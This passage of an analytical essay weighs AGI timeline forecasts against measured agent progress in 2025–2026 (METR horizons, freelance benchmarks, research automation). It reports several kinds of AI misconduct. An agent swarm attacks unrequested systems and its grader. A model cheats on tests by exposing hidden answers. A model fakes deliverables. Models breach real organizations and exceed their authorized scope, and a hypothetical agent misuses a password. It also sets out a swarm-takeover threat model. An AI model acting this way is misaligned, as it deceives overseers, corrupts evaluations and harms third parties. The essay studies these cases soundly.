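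Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg cancelled the second stage, and he had reasons to do so besides any disappointment with agents. Employees were in open revolt, and some investors doubted that Meta was getting enough for its spending on AI. In April, Meta had also begun recording American employees' mouse movements to train its AI, at first with no way to opt out. Zuckerberg's remarks about slow progress, made six weeks after the cancellation, are good evidence that agents disappointed Meta but weaker evidence that he cancelled the second stage for that reason.

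His message to staff also changed. In a June memo he wrote "I don't want to overpromise" and said that moving people into new roles would let Meta transfer some back if it had made mistakes, according to News Times (2026). DNA India's *Will Meta lay off 60% of its employees?* reports that he now talked more about making employees and small teams productive and less about replacing people.

In public, Zuckerberg was promoting a personal assistant. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes his August essay about AI that helps people sleep, exercise and bake, while rivals were selling agents for work. He had already promised "personal superintelligence" in July 2025, when he also wrote of seeing "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves (Fortune, 2025). That promise came before the internal plan to replace staff, so the August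 essay may not be the retreat from agents as workers that it looks like.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

About ten weeks after Zuckerberg's meeting, Amodei (2026) raised the opposite problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down the improvement of their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them.

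The incident did little economic damage. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
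3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but he was not asking companies to stop training models. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because models then could not act as agents "in any coherent way" and studying them would not have taught much. His argument for slowing down in 2026 therefore assumes that models can now act as agents.

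Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In July, Fortune (2026) had quoted him calling the prospect of superintelligence "hugely positive". The two statements are compatible, since a person can want a technology and still want it developed more slowly. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the proposal.

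Outside evidence for the acceleration came in November, when METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, relays two doubts about the study: Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and its spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. The post accepts that AI is helping to build better AI, but finds almost no evidence that AI can plan and develop its successor without people.

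In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. The initial wait would be 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted its own waiting period as an experiment.

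That period is only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and giving other companies a reason to race too.

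### Too slow in July, too fast in September

Zuckerberg and Amodei were largely describing different periods. Zuckerberg's four months ran from about March to the end of June, while Amodei said the acceleration began around the summer. Zuckerberg was also comparing agents with what his executives had expected in January and February, shortly after the improvement that had changed Karpathy's mind. Agents could have improved a lot after that and still fallen short of a plan to cut some teams by more than half.

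They were also talking about different work. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and AI research includes many, such as the experiments in Karpathy's autoresearch. Meta needed agents to make changes users would notice without disrupting its services. An agent can write three times as much code without being better at deciding what a product needs.

The two uses also require different levels of reliability, so agents can become dangerous well before they are dependable employees. Suppose an agent succeeds on one attempt in 100. Nobody would employ it as a bookkeeper, but a swarm of such agents that made 500 independent attacks on a computer system would have a 99% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.99^500).

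Meta's engineers and Amodei both worried, in part, about agents doing harmful things that nobody had requested, as in the "disruptive actions" at Meta and the attack on Hugging Face. At Meta this behavior made the agents' work less valuable, and Amodei thought it could be catastrophic in more capable agents.

### Why the statements changed

| Speaker | Earlier statement | Later statement | Change |
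|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | June 2025: agents do real cognitive work, with coding as the example | Narrower claim |
| Altman | January 2025: as above | October 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | Different word and measure |
| Amodei | March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within six months | June 2026: AI writes most of the code at major AI companies | Narrower claim |
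| Amodei | October 2025: AI better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | June 2026: powerful AI likely if scaling continues for a year or two | Slightly later date |
| Zuckerberg | January 2026: small groups of people oversee agents that do much of the work | July 2026: more significant benefits in three to six months, from more productive teams | Later date and different measure |
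| Hassabis | March 2025: human-level AI in five to ten years | January 2026: about a 50% chance by the end of the decade | None |
| Nadella | February 2025: economic growth is the real benchmark | Autumn 2025: the same | None |

Evidence best explains the narrower claims. By mid-2025, coding agents were useful but agents for errands were much less so, and Altman's choice of example reflected that. Zuckerberg had figures from his own company. But evidence does not explain why neither Altman nor Amodei mentioned the earlier predictions when making the later ones.

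Product launches only partly explain Altman's public statements. He had something to sell when he wrote about agents joining the workforce in "Reflections", which appeared 17 days before Operator. But he had at least as much reason to exaggerate at the launch of GPT-5, where he volunteered one of the model's main weaknesses.

Investors gave Zuckerberg a reason to promise that agents would save money. Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) reports that Meta expected to increase its capital spending by at least 60% in 2026 and that its free cash flow was set to fall by 83%. It links the layoffs to the need to protect margins and reassure investors. By late July, Meta's cash flow had fallen by 91%, according to Ortutay's *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (2026). Zuckerberg's admission about agents is more credible than a promise to shareholders would be,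 because he made it to employees and Reuters learned of it from a recording.

Amodei's warning is harder to assess. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote the September essay, and Alberto mentions people who read it as marketing. A company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but one morning's share price doesn't show whether marketing or concern about risk mattered more. Amodei had been writing about the risks of AI for years, and a company that postpones a new model can lose customers.

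Karpathy blamed fundraising for much of the over-prediction, but some of it came from journalists. Altman had written that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce in 2025. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) changed "may" to "will" in its opening and dropped "first". Newport cites an Axios article that condensed Weil's remarks about paperwork and hotel rooms into "2025 is the year of AI agents".

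## Whether a decade was a pessimistic forecast

Soon after the interview, Karpathy posted on X that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with the talk at AI house parties in San Francisco, but "still quite optimistic" compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". He thought ten years should count as bullish.

If Karpathy's ten-year forecast was five to ten times too long for the people at those parties, they expected AGI within one or two years, by late 2027 at the latest. Mowshowitz quoted the post, did the same calculation, and concluded that the parties "must be crazy". Most people he followed expected AGI in four to ten years, and he thought even the *AI 2027* forecast had moved to about 2029. Karpathy was therefore at the slow end of the usual range.

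Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch liked the post as a "not-doomer, not-skeptic" position. He also quotes a July 2025 forum post whose writer had just become more cautious, extending their forecast for AI that could automate over 95% of 2022's remote jobs from about three years to about four. Ten years sounded slow to people who considered that one-year extension cautious.

### How the press and investors took it

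The interview came out at a gloomy time for AI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recalls that the public thought GPT-5 had flopped, although it fit the existing trend. He says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Patel's interviews about the abilities AI lacked dominated discussion inside the industry.

The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* counted Karpathy among "a growing group of critics" who saw language models as useful but fundamentally limited. Miessler (2025) wrote in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* that many people took the interview as a victory for Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. Miessler disagreed, arguing that such debates usually depend on how people define AGI. The newsletter Understanding AI interpreted Karpathy's remarks as frustration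 with both extremes, and noted that he had called himself "overall very bullish on technology".

TBPN Digest's *Karpathy says AGI is a decade away* (2025), published on the Monday after the interview, reported that X users panicked while the stock market barely moved. It suggested that investors were treating AI as ordinary growth at the big cloud companies. One day of trading is weak evidence for that explanation, but it counts against the idea that the interview burst a bubble.

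TBPN Digest also argued that Oracle's $300 billion, five-year commitment to build data centres for OpenAI would pay off only if breakthroughs came within three to five years, before the equipment lost its value. Breakthroughs that took ten years would come too late for an investor in that position, even if that pace were fast by historical standards.

The deadline may be less strict than that. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that many AI chips were still in full use six to eight years after manufacture, and that renting an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, cost 50% more than the previous December. He thought the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if current trends lasted another couple of years. Investors can therefore profit from agents that fall far short of AGI.

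### What 2035 would have to look like

Karpathy's forecast about agents is right only if employers come to prefer an agent to a person for ordinary desk work by 2035, but not much earlier. He gave no range, so it is unclear how far off the date could be before the forecast counted as wrong. If employers made that choice in 2029, ten years would clearly have been too pessimistic.

Even with physical work excluded, AGI as Karpathy defines it would have to match people at every economically valuable task, so an agent could be a good bookkeeper and still not qualify. He guessed that purely digital knowledge work made up 10% to 20% of the economy, or a few trillion dollars in the United States alone.

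He predicted no visible change in economic growth. If agents were doing most desk jobs in 2035 while the economy grew at 10% a year, he would have been right about the technology but wrong about its effect on growth.

### Human-level workers and 2% growth

Karpathy told Patel that he had once looked for AI in the GDP figures, expecting a rise, and then for computers and mobile phones, and could not find any of them. The first iPhone had no App Store, and later features spread so gradually that their effects did not stand out from the existing trend. Patel asked whether AI would merely help keep growth at 2%, as the internet had, and Karpathy agreed. This is a reasonable account of earlier technologies, since growth might have slowed without them.

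Patel replied that economic growth had sped up before. He put it at about 0.2% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 2% afterwards, and said no single invention had caused the change. He said Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10% a year for decades because they had many capable people ready to use new resources. He also questioned whether adoption had to be slow. Talented immigrants find jobs or start companies without anyone planning how they will fit into the economy, and he expected human-level AI to do the same.

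Karpathy answered that computers had also replaced labour, since people used to calculate by hand, and that self-driving cars were now replacing labour too. He was suspicious of economic records from before the Industrial Revolution. He thought people were imagining a "God in a box", whereas real systems would do some things, fail at others and spread gradually.

But a system that fails at many jobs does not meet Karpathy's definition of AGI. His reply works for the years before AGI but is much weaker for the years after. Gradual progress would also spread the economic gains over a longer period without reducing them.

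AI's effect on output depends heavily on how much of the economy is knowledge work. If knowledge work is 15% of the economy, the middle of Karpathy's range, and AI takes over 80% of it, AI would be doing 12% of the economy's work. Total output would then rise by about 12%, assuming the people it replaces produce as much elsewhere and the AI costs little to run. Mowshowitz thought knowledge work was closer to 75% of economic value and imagined AI providing 60% of that, or 45% of the whole economy.

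| Share of output that AI takes over | Extra growth a year if it takes 10 years | Extra growth a year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (based on Karpathy's estimate) | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| 45% (Mowshowitz's estimate) | 3.8 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |

AI's effect could be hard to find in the statistics with Karpathy's share and slow adoption, while growth would nearly triple with Mowshowitz's share and fast adoption. Neither share is reliable, because Karpathy was guessing and Mowshowitz partly relied on figures from a Claude model. The calculation also leaves out Patel's main point, that billions of additional workers would create new products and ideas as well as take over existing tasks.

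Mowshowitz accused Karpathy of refusing to "pick a side", because he also said the growth curve would become "extremely vertical". Strictly, both statements can be true. An economy growing at 2% doubles every 35 years, and each doubling adds more than the last, so its curve keeps getting steeper. But the curve would steepen without AI too, so Karpathy's further claim that life on it will feel "very foreign" has little support.

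The forecast of human-level workers does not depend on the growth claim. Companies might take years to reorganize after 2035, so growth could stay near 2% for a while even if the agents arrived on time. Permanent 2% growth is much harder to believe if machines can do every desk job and help design their successors.

### The forecast beside others

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. Karpathy's ten-year forecast falls within that range, but he was predicting an agent useful enough to hire as an employee, while Sutskever was predicting a learner that might know very little when a company first deployed it.

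A year later, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo said companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil thought there was a 50% chance of full automation by 2040.

They disagreed mainly about what would happen if AI systems improved AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Kokotajlo thought each improvement would probably help produce the next, accelerating progress enormously. Erdil gave this only a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Despite his later date, he expected progress to continue, with AI in 2027 able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots folding laundry at roughly human speed.

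The table orders forecasts by date and includes some that appeared earlier:

| Forecaster | What is to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, cited in October 2025 | AGI | 2025 or 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | At least a 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
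| Altman, cited in October 2025 | AI that surpasses any person in any specialty | By 2030 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents one would hire, and AGI | About 2035 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
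| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

(Roytburg reports the forecasts by Musk and Altman, and Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, quotes Clark's.)

Karpathy's forecast is later than those of most people running AI companies, but 15 years earlier than the expert panel's. The panel's date is later partly because its AI has to beat nearly all professionals, while Karpathy's has to match people. The panel's date also assumes that such AI arrives this century. The table mixes medians and probabilities with Karpathy's single round number. Those who forecast in 2026 had also seen about six months to a year more progress than he had.

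Yann LeCun does not belong in the table, because he rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. Karpathy was more optimistic than LeCun about that approach.

The forecast is therefore pessimistic only compared with the shortest timelines, and even then we can't infer much from that about how much time there is to prepare. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wanted people to accept both that much AI marketing was nonsense and that a staggering transformation was 5 to 20 years away. Wiblin called one part of *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* "Even long timelines are short".

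### Karpathy since the interview

Wiblin says Karpathy "completely reversed his view" within two months. On 26 December 2025, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and could be ten times more powerful if he combined the available tools properly. He called his failure to do so a "skill issue", the same complaint Mowshowitz had made about accountants in October. Karpathy had reversed his view of coding agents, but he did not mention continual learning, computer use or the ten-year forecast in the post.

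His move to Anthropic suggests he also changed his mind about AI research. In October he cited models' weakness at writing new kinds of code as a reason for longer timelines. By May 2026 he was setting up a team to speed up pre-training research with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*. He expected the next few years to be "especially formative", which fits either a shorter forecast or the old one.

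In October 2026 he described a widening gap between users. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view that the most advanced agents can finish in weeks what might take top professionals years. He estimated that about 20 million people use leading models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics, while about 6 billion have barely used a language model. He wrote that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", while a few feel "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

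This fits his expectation that AI would take time to spread. But he had also predicted smooth progress, and a few thousand people doing years of work in weeks sounds more like the sudden jump he doubted. His employer now sells these systems, so he has more reason to praise them than he did in 2025.

Karpathy does not appear to have publicly restated or withdrawn the ten-year figure. Mowshowitz, who had called a decade "an eternity" for fixing agents, wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but added that it might not.

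## Agent progress from October 2025 to late 2026

By late November 2026, Karpathy's ten-year forecast could be checked against a little over a year of results. Coding and computer use are only parts of a job, so broader measures are a better guide to whether agents are becoming employable. The main ones are the length of task agents can finish, the share of paid projects they complete to a client's standard, and how much research they do for the companies that build them.

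### Task length

METR's time horizon compares agents with skilled people who are new to a project. METR pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results of the whole set:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

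Here t is the time people need to complete a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% success rate at length h is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

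| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR gave GPT-5 a range of 117 to 480 minutes and Opus 4.5 a range of 170 to 729 minutes, so the increase between them could be noise. Over the whole period of about seven months, horizons rose by a factor of at least 4.5, which is much harder to explain as noise. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

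Fox wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that "we've just lost our yardstick" when the longest time horizon METR had published was twelve hours. METR's task set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate would fall to half. METR therefore calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

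The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included uncertainty about how long tasks take humans in METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, probably because an error that makes all tasks look too long affects old and new models alike. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

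Cheating made the values even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons, depending on how it treated runs with cheating, and considered none of them robust.

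Suppose an agent solves five of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the scorer excludes those three runs. An employer would want the 50% figure, but the scorer can calculate it only if someone detects the cheating.

By September METR was using a few demanding tests instead of the full set. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November it published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities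 were still growing exponentially but models were weaker at work requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If task length were all that mattered, ten years would be far too long an estimate. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working month (167 hours) in a little over a year, and to a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028. Even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach a working year in 2030.

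However, METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and require no knowledge of a particular company. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer, and someone who already knows the project might be much faster. Its staff also warn against reading much into horizons of months or years. METR (2026) pointed out in January that most work that takes a person months involves other people, and none of its tasks do. The results are consistent with agents taking much less than ten years to handle work that one person could do from a written brief, but they don't cover the rest of the job.

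### Paid projects

Freelance work is a closer match for Karpathy's standard because clients actually buy it. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

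*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the month of Karpathy's interview. The best agent then passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 also tops Scale Labs' leaderboard.

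Some of the increase comes from the larger budgets and better tools given to the newer agents. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves improved, although an employer buys the whole system and may not care which part got better.

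If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every attempt, each acceptable project would cost about $950, 50% more than the $633 that freelancers charged on average. The actual figure is lower because many attempts end below the limit, but it excludes the cost of checking which results are acceptable.

Evaluating agents' work is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall verdicts on older models matched those of people. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it used an image generator to make a convincing picture instead. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice the problem, and agents are still weak at using such programs.

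Agents were also no less successful on index projects that take people longer. They could not transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a trained musician, but they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A METR horizon is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent can do.

Newer models score similarly low on another test of professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 valuable fields, including chip design, finance and law. The Turkish site Tamindir reports the results in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* ("The best AI agent could not pass 12% in a new test", 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, at about $51 per task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law.

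The low scores partly reflect safety filters, which block some work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Astra came first when the fields with active filters were excluded. The tasks come from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies and benefit if models appear to need more of it.

Agents' progress on the Remote Labor Index in the first eight months was consistent with a timeline much shorter than ten years. They would pass half of the projects after another 21 months if their pass rate kept rising linearly, or after another five months if it kept growing at the same exponential rate. Neither projection is reliable, because the harness and budgets changed between the two measurements. The index also excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. Full-time employees do both, so even passing nearly every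 project in the index would not show that agents can do these parts of the job.

### Research inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which OpenAI's definition allows. Ordinary interns also need help, but one who needed it on most days would be of little use to the employer in Karpathy's analogy, who is trying to save staff time.

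Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finish its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks come from real work, so they are better evidence than a benchmark, though OpenAI made the estimates itself. Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished may need substantial correction.

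Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep them for three months. When researchers were asked the same question about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam treats the internal data as a reason to distrust METR's chart. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. People who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, but adjusting for that would still leave the estimates three or four times as long. He finds that the length of tasks agents could complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew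 much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the chart implied.

The rapid gains in OpenAI's table and Naam's slow growth can both be right. If the two groups of tasks are represented by lengths of three and six hours, a METR-style curve through each month's figures crosses 50% success at 54 minutes in March and 141 minutes in October, which is one doubling every five months. The same curves cross 80% at 13 and 17 minutes. Two points are too few to fix a curve, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks as they improved. But the pattern is what one would expect if agents were learning to do more kinds of long task while still failing at some short ones. The 50% trend fits a path shorter than ten years, while the 80% trend could easily fit one that takes ten.

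Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put that share at 26%, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure shows rapid change in how the company works but can't establish how good the work is.

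METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more independent, but outsiders can't check it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3 and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

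Staff impressions are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The figures may differ because researchers who write code 12 times as fast still have to wait for experiments, or because they overestimate the benefit.

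*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether agents could do research from start to finish. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the authors judged the results with their own answers already in mind. Still, their verdict agrees with METR's finding that agents could build an evaluation but not a useful one.

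Neither result is enough to predict when agents will have good research judgement, because each was a first measurement. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also started close to zero and then rose quickly. If METR's staff still reject every design after another year of rapid progress in coding, there will be a much stronger case that good research judgement is a long way off.

### Staying within instructions

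An agent can score well on all these measures and still do things its operator never authorized. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

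In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also attributes the decision to safety concerns. By November Mowshowitz was comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best model, so any pause in development was short.

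Suppose a company asks an agent to get an invoice paid by Friday, and the manager who must approve it is away. The agent finds the manager's password in a shared file and approves the payment itself. The supplier is paid on time, so a test that checks only for payment would count this as a success, but an employee who did the same could be fired, even if the invoice was correct.

In October 2025, Karpathy listed things agents could not do. Staying within one's authority is a separate requirement, which employers rarely write down because they expect it of any competent adult. It mattered less when agents could do little, because an agent that can't operate the payment system can't misuse it. An agent with computer use and a good memory has many more ways to exceed its instructions, so fixing every item on Karpathy's list could make this problem worse.

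Byrnes warned in 2025 that agents would pursue a reward in ways nobody intended, but he was writing about the safety of future AI. The incidents of 2026 made this behavior a practical problem for employers. A company can limit an agent's access, but then the agent can do less of the job. The company can also have people approve each important action, but that uses up the staff time it hoped to save.

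No regular series of measurements shows whether agents' conduct is improving. On OpenAI's internal computer-use test, GPT-6 Astra behaved badly far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company shelved the next Astra model. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's cybersecurity trials, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cases, though some of those breaches may have been minor. These results come from different tests and give no trend, so they don't support either a ten-year timeline or a faster one.

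They do suggest that the required standard will be high. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 led to a serious breach, it would have ten breaches a day. The agent would already have four nines. If Karpathy's rule also holds for conduct, cutting breaches to one a day would take as much work as each previous nine.
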